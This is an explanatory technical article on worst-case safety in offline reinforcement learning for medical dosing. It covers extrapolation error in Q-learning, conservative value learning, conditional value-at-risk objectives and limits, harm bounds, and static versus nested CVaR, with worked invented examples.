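# Worst-case safety in offline reinforcement learning for medical dosing: CVaR objectives, conservative value learning and their limits

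## How dosing policies are learned from past patient records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a rule for making a series of decisions, using a numerical score for how things turn out. Offline reinforcement learning does this from a fixed set of records, without trying out new decisions. In medical dosing, the records are past patients' charts, and the learned rule, called a dosing policy, takes a patient's current condition and returns a dose. Much of the work concerns intensive care. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026), which covers sedatives and painkillers, lists earlier studies of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), intravenous fluids, insulin, the anticoagulant heparin and mechanical ventilation.

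The standard aim is a good average result, but the average can look fine while a few patients come to serious harm. Two families of methods try to prevent this. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) methods score a policy by its worst outcomes. Conservative value learning lowers the estimated value of doses that rarely appear in the records. The two address different problems, both of which come from how dosing policies are learned.

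### Dosing as a sequence of decisions

In intensive care, staff check a patient's blood glucose at irregular intervals and adjust the rate of an insulin drip. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, turned the records of this routine into a dataset for offline reinforcement learning. It holds 376,310 decisions from 13,652 infusion episodes in 12,209 patients, all from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a single American institution.

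Every decision in the dataset has four parts. The *state* is up to 400 events from the previous seven days of the patient's chart, covering 140 kinds of measurement, drug and demographic fact. The *dose* (called the "action" in the general literature) is whether the clinician left the drip alone, stopped it or changed it by some number of units per hour around the time of the glucose check. The *reward* is a number computed from the next glucose reading. The *next state* is the chart at the next check, whenever that comes.

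Frost and Harris drop every dose change of more than 5.5 units per hour as an outlier, so a policy trained on the dataset has no example of a larger one. In sepsis, *medR* (2026) sorts fluids and vasopressors into five bins each, which gives 25 possible dose combinations for 7,501 patients with 46 recorded features each. The recorded state is also incomplete, because staff see cues at the bedside that they never chart, as Frost and Harris mention. If a nurse cuts the insulin because a patient looks unwell, the records show a cut followed by a bad outcome, and an algorithm may wrongly attribute the outcome to the cut.

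The reward deserves the most suspicion because someone has to design it. Frost and Harris say theirs heavily penalizes low and high glucose. Evaluating their formula as printed gives about +0.51 for a next reading of 110 mg/dL, −0.31 for a dangerously low 40 and −0.29 for a high 300, so one good reading more than offsets one severe low. For heparin, *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies* (Lim, Park and Lee, 2024) gives roughly +1 when a clotting test called aPTT falls between 60 and 100 seconds and roughly −1 otherwise, so readings of 110 and 200 seconds score the same. In *OMG-RL*, Lim and Lee (2024) object to rewards based on a single lab value because clinicians also weigh other illnesses, other drugs and emergencies. All the mathematics below takes the reward as given.

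### Returns, policies and the value of a dose

The *return*, $Z$, is the sum of the rewards over a whole course of treatment, and higher is better. Most algorithms also shrink later rewards using a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1; one version of the insulin experiments uses 0.95 per decision.

A *policy*, $\pi$, is any rule that maps a state to a dose. The *behaviour policy*, $\pi_b$, is the unwritten rule that, in effect, the clinicians in the records followed. It blends the habits of many people and determines which doses the records contain.

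The central object is the *value function*, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the average return for a patient in state $s$ who receives dose $a$ now and the doses $\pi$ prescribes from then on. If $Q$ is correct, dosing only requires computing the value of each available dose and choosing the one with the highest value.

The difficulty is estimating $Q$ for a policy that no clinician ever followed from start to finish. Reinforcement learning gets around this with the Bellman equation, which breaks a long course of treatment into single steps:

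$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma\,Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward that follows the dose, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the dose that $\pi$ would give there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways a patient might respond. The value of a dose now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing treatment under $\pi$. Training starts with a rough estimate of $Q$, usually a neural network, then repeatedly computes the right-hand side for every recorded decision and moves the left-hand side towards it. In Q-learning, the most common scheme, $a'$ is the dose with the highest current estimate of $Q$.

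The records contain the patient's state $s$, the dose $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The next dose $a'$ comes instead from the policy being learned, so it may be one that no clinician gave to any patient in state $s'$.

### Why the learning has to be offline

Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, with the computer adjusting its actions according to their results. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used tutorial, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) rule out treating patients with a partly trained policy and expect clinicians to hesitate even over a fully trained one. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), who worked with diabetes and sepsis records, also conclude in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* that trying different treatments on patients for the sake of learning is too unsafe to allow.

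When past patient records are the only data available, learning a dosing policy requires estimating what would have happened if clinicians had made different decisions. A policy can only improve on the clinicians by sometimes departing from what they did, and the records contain fewer examples of those departures. *Coverage* is how well the records represent the states and doses that a new policy would reach.

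Poor coverage causes problems even in the easy case where a learner only has to imitate and every recorded state is labelled with the best possible dose. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per decision on states like the recorded ones, over a course of $T$ decisions. Levine and colleagues set out the known result that the best available bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as $T^2\varepsilon$. If the learner could follow its own policy and get labels for the states it reached, the bound would grow only as $T\varepsilon$. The insulin episodes average about 28 decisions, so with an error rate of 1%, and leaving out a constant, the bounds are roughly 8 mistakes and 0.3. These are bounds, not forecasts. They differ because one wrong dose takes the patient into a state unlike those in the records, where further wrong doses become more likely.

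### How an unrecorded dose comes to look good

Unlike imitation, Q-learning has to estimate the value of doses that nobody gave. Suppose that at one glucose check, the clinicians in the records either left the drip unchanged, with a true value of 5, or cut it slightly, with a true value of 4. None of them raised it by five units, which would have had a true value of −20. But a neural network returns a value for any input, and for this dose it happens to return 12.

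Training corrects an estimate by comparing it with what happened next, but the records contain no outcome for this dose, so the estimate of 12 goes uncorrected. The Bellman update then uses it to value the decision just before. It takes the highest value available at the coming check, which is 12 when it should be 5, and (with $\gamma$ = 0.95 and no immediate reward) sets the value of the earlier dose to 11.4 instead of 4.75, even though clinicians may have given that dose thousands of times. One decision further back, the value is 10.8 instead of 4.5. The error spreads to earlier decisions in the course of treatment, and the finished policy recommends the five-unit rise.

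The error could also have been in the other direction. If the network had returned −40, the update would have passed over the dose and no harm would have followed. But taking a maximum favours estimates that are too high. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) named the underlying fault *extrapolation error* and explained that maximisation turns errors with no fixed direction into persistent overestimation. When more of the candidate doses have few records behind them, there are more chances for one to get a wrongly high estimate.

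Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote the spread down as an inequality. Let $\zeta_k$ be the total error in the estimate after $k$ rounds of updating, and $\delta_k$ the fresh error that round $k$ adds. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\;\le\;\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\,\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

Each round carries over the worst error from the next state, slightly discounted, and adds new error. Even if the new error never exceeds some $\delta$, the accumulated error can approach $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.95$. For unrecorded doses, there is no reason to expect $\delta$ to be small, because training never directly reduces the error there.

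In online learning, this error is partly self-correcting. If a policy overestimates a dose, it tries that dose, gets a poor result, and the estimate falls. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that overestimating unfamiliar actions can even help online, because it drives exploration. Offline learning lacks this correction because the policy can't try the dose and observe the result.

The experiments used simulated robots, not patients. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on recordings of expert control of a running robot. Its learned values were large and positive, but its actual returns were negative, and adding more recordings did not close the gap. Levine and colleagues note that performance in the same experiment rose at first and then dropped sharply as training continued. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two copies of one algorithm on identical data from a hopping robot. One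 copy generated the data by controlling the robot, and the other only learned from the recorded data. The second copy did much worse in every trial.

The evidence for dosing is less direct. Lim and colleagues used 1,911 heparin admissions to compare plain deep Q-learning with a version that considers only doses at least 30% as likely as the clinicians' most likely choice. The restricted version had an estimated return of 3.48, against 0.12 for the plain one and −2.47 for the clinicians. These results fit the account above but don't prove it, because all three figures are estimates from old records and nobody treated a patient with either policy. Even the restricted policy chose high heparin doses more often than the clinicians had.

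Nambiar and colleagues point out that a policy that overrates unfamiliar doses can select unsafe ones. Conservative value learning counters this by lowering the estimated values of unfamiliar doses during training. Its most widely used form is Conservative Q-learning (CQL).

### Outcome randomness and ignorance

Even if all of this went right and every estimate of $Q$ were exact, a policy could still hurt people. The following invented example concerns a single choice between two doses, H and L, and its numbers have no clinical meaning.

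| Dose | Usual outcome | Less common outcome | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | +10 in 97% of patients | −100 in 3% (severe hypoglycaemia) | 6.7 |
| L | +6 in 90% of patients | 0 in 10% | 5.4 |

The mean is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7 for H and 0.90 × 6 + 0.10 × 0 = 5.4 for L, so a policy that maximises the mean chooses H. About 30 of every 1,000 patients who receive H will have severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose), compared with none of those who receive L.

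The estimates here are correct. $Q$ is an average, which hides the catastrophes under H, and H has the better average. Scoring severe hypoglycaemia at −144 instead of −100 would lower H's mean to just below L's and reverse the choice. But the policy's safety would then depend on which of those numbers the designer chose, and the insulin and heparin rewards above give little confidence that designers choose such numbers with the worst outcomes in mind.

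The 3% is *outcome randomness*, or aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data there is. Ten million records of dose H would give a very precise estimate of the 3% but would not lower it. The made-up value of 12 for the five-unit rise reflects *ignorance from missing data*, or epistemic uncertainty, which a few hundred accurate records of that dose would remove. Ignorance also affects doses that the records do contain. Fujimoto and colleagues note that when patients respond randomly, any finite set of records gives a distorted picture of how often each response occurs. Someone with only five records of H could easily see only good outcomes.

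The line between the two depends partly on what the charts record. For example, the 3% may be mostly patients who had stopped eating, but nobody recorded meals. With more charts of the same kind, the risk would still look like pure chance, but adding a column for meals might explain most of it.

Which remedy can work depends on this distinction. Lowering the estimated value of rarely recorded doses does not affect H if clinicians prescribed it every day, because the records then contain H thousands of times and its estimated mean of 6.7 is correct. Changing the objective to give the worst outcomes more weight than they have in an average would favour L. This change would help little with the five-unit rise, because the network's estimates of the worst outcomes would be as unfounded as its estimate of the average.

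## Conditional value-at-risk: averaging the worst outcomes

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level α is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose 1,000 patients receive dose H from the example above. About 30 have a return of −100, and the rest have a return of +10. At α = 0.1, CVaR covers the worst 100 patients, 30 at −100 and 70 at +10, so it is −23. For dose L, the worst 100 patients all have a return of 0, so its CVaR is 0. H has the higher mean return, 6.7 against 5.4, but a policy that maximises CVaR chooses L.

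CVaR comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall. The finance literature usually measures losses instead of returns and often writes the level as 1 − α. The formulas below use returns, so higher values are better.

### Value-at-risk and the true worst case

Banks already had a measure called *value-at-risk*. At level α, it is the smallest value $x$ such that at least a fraction α of outcomes are at or below $x$. On the list of 1,000 patients, value-at-risk at the 10% level is the return of the 100th patient, which is +10 for H and 0 for L. H looks much better by this measure because the catastrophes take up only 3% of the list, too few to reach the 100th patient.

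Value-at-risk also does not reflect how bad the catastrophes are. If severe hypoglycaemia scored −1,000 instead of −100, the value-at-risk of H would still be +10, while its CVaR would fall from −23 to −293. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) describe value-at-risk as the smallest loss among the worst cases and CVaR as the expected loss among them.

Value-at-risk is also ambiguous for dose L. Exactly 10% of its patients have a return of 0, so the 10% mark falls between 0 and 6. For such cases, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) distinguishes a lower quantile (here 0) from an upper one (here 6), and value-at-risk depends on which is used. The CVaR of L is 0 with either.

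The worst case is the lowest possible return, which is −100 for H and 0 for L. A rule that maximises this value would avoid H even if severe hypoglycaemia affected only one patient in ten million. Almost any drug can kill somebody, so a worst-case rule is poor at distinguishing between doses. CVaR ranges from the mean return at α = 1 to the worst case as α approaches 0.

### Two formulas for CVaR

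Write $q_u(Z)$ for the $u$-quantile of the return, so that $q_{0.1}(Z)$ is the value-at-risk at α = 0.1. Acerbi and Tasche show that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(Z)\,du$$

For H, the quantile is −100 up to $u$ = 0.03 and +10 after that. The integral up to 0.1 is 0.03 × (−100) + 0.07 × 10 = −2.3, and dividing by 0.1 gives −23 again.

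Averaging all the returns at or below the value-at-risk gives the CVaR for continuous distributions, as Acerbi and Tasche show, but it can fail when many outcomes share one value. For H, the value-at-risk is +10 and every patient's return is at or below +10, so this average is 6.7, which is the plain mean and far from the CVaR. Shared values are common in dosing, since death is a yes-or-no outcome and the heparin reward described earlier takes roughly the values +1 and −1.

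The formula that made CVaR practical to optimise is due to Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. In terms of returns, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_b\left\{\,b-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b-Z,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

Here $b$ is a trial threshold. The formula takes the average amount by which returns fall short of $b$, divides it by α and subtracts the result from $b$. For H, a threshold of 0 gives 0 − 10 × (0.03 × 100) = −30, a threshold of 10 gives 10 − 10 × (0.03 × 110) = −23, and a threshold of 20 gives −113. The maximum is −23, at a threshold equal to the value-at-risk, so the formula does not require knowing the value-at-risk beforehand.

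The expectation inside the braces is an average, which a computer can estimate from a sample of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev also prove that searching over decisions and thresholds together gives the same best decision as minimizing CVaR directly. In their portfolio problems the joint search is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. That guarantee is lost when the dosing policy is a neural network, though the formula still holds. The 1999 paper assumes continuous distributions. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the theory to discrete outcomes.

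### What coherence requires

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for any measure of risk and called a measure that has all four *coherent*. When the measure is applied to returns, a policy that does at least as well as another in every possible case must score at least as high. Adding a fixed amount to every return must raise the score by that amount, and doubling every return must double the score. The score of a sum of returns must be at least the sum of their separate scores.

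CVaR has all four properties, but value-at-risk lacks the last. Acerbi and Tasche prove this using two risky bonds that never default together, and the same numbers can describe two complications of a drug. Suppose each complication affects 6% of patients and lowers the return by 100, and no patient gets both. At α = 0.1, each complication alone has a value-at-risk of 0, because 6% is less than 10%. Together they affect 12% of patients, so the value-at-risk of the total is −100. A hospital that used value-at-risk to check each complication separately would find nothing wrong with either. With CVaR, each complication scores −60 and the total scores −100, so adding the separate scores gives −120, which overstates the combined risk instead of missing it.

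### Trading the average against the tail

Maximising CVaR alone ignores everything that happens to the other 90% of patients. Most applications therefore want some of both, and the *mean–CVaR objective* mixes them using a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$J_\lambda(\pi)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[Z]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)$$

In the example, dose H is better than dose L by 1.3 on the mean and worse by 23 on CVaR. The two doses tie when (1 − λ) × 1.3 = λ × 23, which gives λ ≈ 0.053. When λ is larger than this, L scores better on the combined objective.

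A weight of λ = 5% is misleading on its own because it doesn't show how much more the worst outcomes count. In the mixed objective, an outcome in the worst fraction α counts $1+\lambda/(\alpha(1-\lambda))$ times as much as any other outcome. This factor is about 1.6 at the tipping point. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1 it is 11, so giving the mean and the tail equal weight makes each patient in the worst tenth count as much as eleven others. The right factor can't be determined from data alone, because it depends on how much ordinary benefit people are willing to give up to spare a few patients. It would help if studies reported this factor next to λ so that clinicians could challenge it.

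CVaR puts extra weight on whichever outcomes score worst. This has an effect similar to a larger penalty for hypoglycaemia in the reward, but nobody has to name the dangerous events in advance.

### A penalty or a limit

Under the mean–CVaR objective, a high enough average can offset a bad tail. The alternative is to set a limit on CVaR and maximise the mean among the policies that meet it. Rockafellar and Uryasev mention studies of both approaches, and of a third that minimises risk subject to a minimum expected return.

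The choice matters when the benefits of a dangerous dose grow. At λ = 0.1, L scores 4.9 and H scores 3.7, so L is preferred. If the usual outcome of H improves from +10 to +12 while severe hypoglycaemia remains exactly as frequent, the objective for H rises to 5.6 and H is preferred. The improved H still fails a limit that requires a CVaR of at least −10, because its CVaR is −21.6.

A limit on CVaR, however, can lead to a policy that takes all the risk the limit allows. Suppose the policy may assign doses at random and the limit is again −10. The policy with the best mean within that limit gives H to about 39% of patients and L to the rest. Because each extra patient on H raises the mean, this policy brings CVaR down to exactly −10, leaving about 12 in every 1,000 patients with severe hypoglycaemia. The penalty would give everyone the same dose here, since no mixture scores higher than the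 better of the two doses. A limit can also be impossible to meet if patients are so ill that no dose keeps the tail above it, whereas a penalty always returns some policy.

Better ordinary outcomes can bring a policy within a CVaR limit even if its catastrophes are no rarer or milder. The worst tenth of patients under H includes 70 with the usual outcome for every 30 with a catastrophe. If the usual outcome rose to about +29, H would satisfy the limit of −10 with the same catastrophes as before.

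### Choosing α when catastrophes are rare

The rarer catastrophes are, the more CVaR averages them with ordinary outcomes. Suppose severe hypoglycaemia affects 0.1% of patients on H instead of 3%. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes then contains one catastrophe for every 99 good results, so CVaR is (0.001 × (−100) + 0.099 × 10)/0.1 = 8.9, and H easily beats L.

| Level α | H, catastrophe in 3% | H, catastrophe in 0.1% | L |
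|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 6.7 | 9.89 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | −23 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −56 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −100 | −1 | 0 |
| True worst case | −100 | −100 | 0 |

Rockafellar and Uryasev describe the levels 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 as common in finance. For the rarer catastrophe, CVaR at 0.1 and 0.05 gives the same choice as the mean, because L has the better CVaR only when α is below about 0.011.

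The table follows a simple rule. If a loss of size $N$ has probability $p$ below α and every other outcome is 0, CVaR is $-Np/\alpha$, as in Acerbi and Tasche's bond example. CVaR therefore gives a rare event at most 1/α times the weight that the mean gives it. At α = 0.1, an event that affects one patient in 1,000 gets the weight that the mean gives to an event that affects one in 100. Because of the same cap, CVaR is also the lowest average that could result if no outcome became more than 1/α times as likely, so it offers some protection against shifted probabilities.

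Whether that is a defect depends on what −100 stands for. One treatable episode per 1,000 patients may be acceptable if the dose works much better for everyone else. If −100 stands for a death the dose caused, many clinicians would reject that tradeoff, but with α = 0.1 they would not have seen that they were making it.

The obvious remedy is to set α no higher than the probability of the feared event, but this leaves little data to learn from. The worst 0.1% of the 13,652 insulin episodes described earlier is about 14 episodes. Another option is to set CVaR limits at several levels of α, as Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) do in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* to shape the distribution of profits and losses. For example, one could set a modest limit at α = 0.1 and a looser one at α = 0.01. Estimating CVaR at α = 0.01 would still require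 enough records in that tail.

### When the only outcome is survival or death

Suppose a course of treatment ends with a reward of +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies, with no other rewards and no discounting. If the probability of death under a policy is $p$, the mean return is 1 − 2$p$.

If $p$ is below α, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains all the deaths and enough survivors to make up the rest. Its average is

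$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{p\,(-1)+(\alpha-p)\,(+1)}{\alpha}=1-\frac{2p}{\alpha}$$

If $p$ is α or more, the tail contains nothing but deaths and CVaR is −1.

CVaR therefore gives no new information about which policy is better. When mortality is below α, CVaR falls as mortality rises, so it ranks policies in the same order as the mean. Above α, all policies get the same score. At α = 0.1, for example, policies with 12% and 30% mortality both score −1. The mean–CVaR objective avoids this tie only because it includes the mean. For any λ below 1, it gives the policy with lower mortality a higher score, as the mean alone does.

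The tie is more harmful when a policy computes CVaR separately for each patient. A very ill patient may have a 25% risk of death on one dose and a 40% risk on another. At α = 0.1 both doses score −1, so maximising CVaR gives no reason to choose the safer dose for the patients in most danger.

Discounting breaks the tie by making earlier deaths count as worse. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, a death at step 10 counts as about −0.90 and a death at step 50 as about −0.61. When mortality exceeds α, the tail consists of the earliest deaths, and a policy can improve its CVaR by delaying deaths without preventing any. Delaying death may be worth something to patients, but it is hard to justify using γ to set that value. CVaR is useful with a mortality reward only if the return distinguishes more outcomes, such as survival with lasting organ damage.

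### The worst tenth and the patients a dose harms

CVaR describes the outcomes of the patients who do worst under a policy, but those patients may have done equally badly under any other policy. Consider two more invented doses, K and M, and 1,000 patients. Of these, 100 arrive so ill that their return is −50 whichever dose they receive. The other 900 all get +5 if they receive M. If they receive K, 850 of them get +10 and 50 get −40.

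At α = 0.1, the worst tenth under either dose is the same 100 very ill patients, so both doses have a CVaR of −50. K has the higher mean, 1.5 against −0.5, so it scores higher on the mean–CVaR objective for every λ below 1. The 50 patients whom K harms are not in the tail because the 100 very ill patients have worse outcomes.

If the charts show who arrives very ill, computing CVaR separately for patients in different states fixes the problem. Among the other 900 patients, the worst tenth under K consists of 50 at −40 and 40 at +10. This gives K a CVaR of about −17.8, so M, at +5, now ranks higher. But patients whose charts look alike can still respond differently, and that problem is harder to fix.

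Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, starts from the *individual effect*, the difference between a person's outcomes with and without a treatment. In his example, outcomes under two treatments follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, so the treatments tie on any comparison of the curves, including CVaR at every level. Switching treatments harms nobody if each person would have the same outcome under both, but if those who would do well under one would do badly under the other, switching worsens outcomes for the worst-affected tenth by an average of 3.5 standard deviations. Even a perfect randomised trial can't distinguish these cases, because each person receives only one of the treatments.

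Data can provide a bound on the CVaR of individual effects. Kallus takes the average effect in each group of people with the same recorded features, computes the CVaR of those averages, and proves that the CVaR of the individual effects is never higher. A clearly negative result therefore shows that some subgroup of size α does worse under the new treatment. A positive result doesn't rule out harm, since benefits to some people in a group may cancel out harm to others. Ruling it out requires an assumption about how far individuals can differ from their group's average. Kallus applied the method to a hypothetical change in French job-search counselling and found a small average benefit but a negative effect on a substantial part of the population.

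For yes-or-no outcomes, the bounds are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose survival is 80% under both the old dose and the new one. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives formulas that put the share of patients who would live on the old dose but die on the new one between 0 and 20%. Recorded features can narrow this range. If a recorded feature splits the patients into two halves, and the switch lowers survival from 100% to 60% in one half and raises it from 60% to 100% in the other, the share is exactly 20%. Both papers assume that the recorded features account for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Randomisation guarantees this, but hospital charts don't, because they omit the bedside cues mentioned earlier.

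In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints*, Chaoge, Yang and colleagues (2026) learn policies that maximise expected reward while keeping either the proportion of people harmed or the average amount of harm below a chosen threshold. They compare a treatment that helps 70% of patients and harms 20% with one that helps 40% and harms nobody, and argue that high-stakes fields should prefer the second despite its lower average benefit.

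To estimate harm as a single number instead of a range, they assume that one hidden trait, with a bell-shaped distribution, determines a patient's outcome both with and without treatment. Under this assumption, the harm rate in a group of similar patients depends only on the means and spreads of the two outcomes. If the average benefit is 1 and the spreads differ by 1, the treatment harms about 16% of the group. If the spreads are equal, it harms either everyone in the group or no one, which shows how strongly the estimate depends on the assumption.

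Chaoge and colleagues acknowledge that no data can test the assumption, and that it may fail when a treatment introduces a new mechanism or when the hidden trait has heavy tails. Severe hypoglycaemia caused by insulin looks like an example of both. Their method also handles only a single decision to treat or not, whereas an insulin episode involves dozens of dosing decisions. Still, they try to measure what clinicians usually mean by harm, which CVaR does not measure.

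### What the return leaves out

Even with a well-chosen tail, CVaR reflects only the outcomes that the reward measures. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* offers a test of this, although it maximises expected return rather than CVaR. The study used 47,144 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV to train, validate and test two policies that set hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The reward for one policy penalised only reported pain, averaged over the stay. The other also penalised death up to 30 days after discharge, with a penalty ten times as large as the greatest possible penalty for pain.

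Under the pain-only reward, a patient who reports no pain and dies two weeks after leaving hospital has a perfect return. The worst tenth of returns would come from the patients in most pain, and this patient's return would rank among the best for any choice of α and λ.

The researchers then measured how closely the clinicians' doses in the test records agreed with each policy. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was also associated with higher mortality (a rank correlation of 0.119), while closer agreement with the policy that counted deaths was associated with lower mortality (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. For these patients, the pain-only policy recommended more opioids and less propofol than the clinicians had given, and the other policy recommended the reverse.

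These correlations are weak evidence that one policy is safer. Sicker patients receive different drugs and die more often, and the researchers call the findings preliminary and observational. The policies also work from a summary of each patient's chart that a neural network learned partly by predicting death. A policy could therefore depart from the clinicians' decisions mainly for patients who were likely to die anyway, which would produce a negative correlation even if its doses made no difference. But the two policies used the same records and algorithm, and changing only the reward made them treat the most fragile patients differently.

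Adding a penalty for death to the reward doesn't guarantee that death ranks as the worst outcome either. Without discounting, the tenfold penalty would place every death below every survival, however painful. But the study discounts by 0.99 per hour, which shrinks a penalty at the end of a long stay. If that discount is applied to the published reward from admission, a stay of more than about 15 days that ends in a painless death scores higher than an equally long stay that the patient survives in constant maximal pain. A CVaR computed from those returns would put the survivor deeper in the tail than the patient who died.

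## Risk over a whole course of treatment and risk at each dose

All the CVaR examples so far involve a single choice of dose, but an insulin episode averages about 28 decisions. With many decisions, there are two ways to apply CVaR. *Static CVaR* is the CVaR of the total return over the whole course. *Nested CVaR*, also called iterated or dynamic CVaR, applies CVaR again at every decision. The two can give very different answers for the same patient, and many offline algorithms optimise neither.

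### Why static CVaR has no ordinary Bellman equation

The Bellman equation works because an average of averages is still an average. An algorithm can therefore replace everything that might happen after tomorrow with one number per state, the mean, without losing anything. CVaR doesn't combine this way, because the worst tenth of a large group may come entirely from one subgroup instead of from the worst tenth of each.

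Another invented example has 1,000 patients, two days and no discounting. On day one, 100 patients have a setback and lose 20 points, while the other 900 lose nothing. By day two the setback has passed and all the patients' charts look the same. The choice is then between a standard dose, which changes nothing, and a strong dose, which adds 5 points in 90% of patients and subtracts 30 in the other 10%.

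| Dose after a setback | Dose otherwise | Worst 100 returns | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 100 at −20 | −20 |
| Strong | Strong | 10 at −50, 90 at −30 | −32 |
| Standard | Strong | 90 at −30, 10 at −20 | −29 |
| Strong | Standard | 10 at −50, 90 at −15 | −18.5 |

The best policy gives the strong dose only to patients who had a setback. Those patients make up the whole worst tenth, so raising their average improves CVaR, and the strong dose has the better average (+1.5 against 0). Giving it to anyone else would push new people into the tail. A policy that depends only on the day-two chart can't distinguish the groups and achieves −20 at best. For the mean return, some optimal policy always depends on the current state alone, but Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*,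 point out that this is not always true for CVaR.

Suppose the hospital repeats the calculation on day two for a patient who had the setback, counting only future outcomes. The standard dose has a CVaR of 0 and the strong dose has a CVaR of −30, so the hospital switches to the standard dose. This reversal of preference, when nothing unexpected has happened, is called *time inconsistency*.

Many clinicians would probably prefer the day-two calculation. The plan made at admission exposes someone who has already had a bad day to a 10% chance of a much worse one, because this raises the average outcome of the worst-off group. Static CVaR measures a policy's performance across a population of courses, as seen from admission. It is therefore reasonable for a hospital comparing policies, but awkward for deciding what a particular patient should risk halfway through treatment.

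The same logic makes a static policy more cautious after good luck. When a course has gone well, only its very worst continuations can still land in the tail, so only those affect the objective. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) describes this behaviour as unintuitive but a key feature of static measures.

### Adding a running threshold to the state

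If the right dose depends on how the course has gone so far, one remedy is to put that history into the state. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that a single extra number is enough. Their method starts from the threshold formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, with the search over policies moved inside:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_b\left\{b-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\min_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b-Z,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

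For a fixed threshold $b$, the inner problem is to minimise an average shortfall, and averages do have a Bellman equation. The algorithm only has to know how far the patient is ahead of or behind the threshold. Call this balance $z$. It starts at $-b$, and after each reward $r$ it becomes

$$z'=\frac{z+r}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by the discount factor expresses the balance in the units of the next step's rewards.

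With a threshold of −15 in the two-day example, every patient starts 15 points ahead. A patient who has a setback is 5 points behind on day two. The standard dose leaves a shortfall of 5. The strong dose leaves no shortfall in 90% of cases and a shortfall of 35 in the rest, an average of 3.5, so it is better. A patient without a setback is still 15 points ahead, and the standard dose is better because it leaves no shortfall, while the strong dose leaves 1.5 on average. With the better dose in each case, the average shortfall over all patients is 0.35, and the formula gives −15 − 0.35/0.1 = −18.5, as in the table.

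For offline learning the extra number is easy to obtain, because the records contain the rewards and a program can compute $z$ for any starting threshold. But $z$ is continuous, so adding it makes learning harder by turning even a problem with a handful of states into one with infinitely many. Hau and colleagues report that several researchers considered the approach too inefficient for this reason.

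In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) identify two further difficulties. The method gives no reward until the course ends and the final shortfall is known, so an algorithm has little information about which dose caused it. In a problem with no fixed end, the reward never arrives. The Bellman update then only multiplies the next estimate by γ, and Muni and colleagues prove that its only bounded solution is zero everywhere. The correct solution lies in a narrow class of unbounded functions, and it is unclear how to keep a neural network inside that class.

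### A decomposition that looked exact

Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2015. They added the current risk level to the state instead of the balance, which has the attraction of always lying between 0 and 1. The idea rests on a correct identity due to Pflug and Pichler. If the next state is $s$ with probability $p_s$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(Z\mid s)$$

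Here $\zeta_s$ is the share of the overall tail that comes from state $s$. The shares add up to 1, and no state can contribute more patients than it has. In the two-day example, the setback group makes up the whole tail, so its share is 1 and its new risk level is 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1. CVaR at level 1 is the mean, so those patients should receive the dose with the better mean.

The identity holds for a fixed policy. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues chose the best dose separately for each state and risk level, which swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum. Hau and colleagues proved that the swap is invalid, using a counterexample small enough to check by hand.

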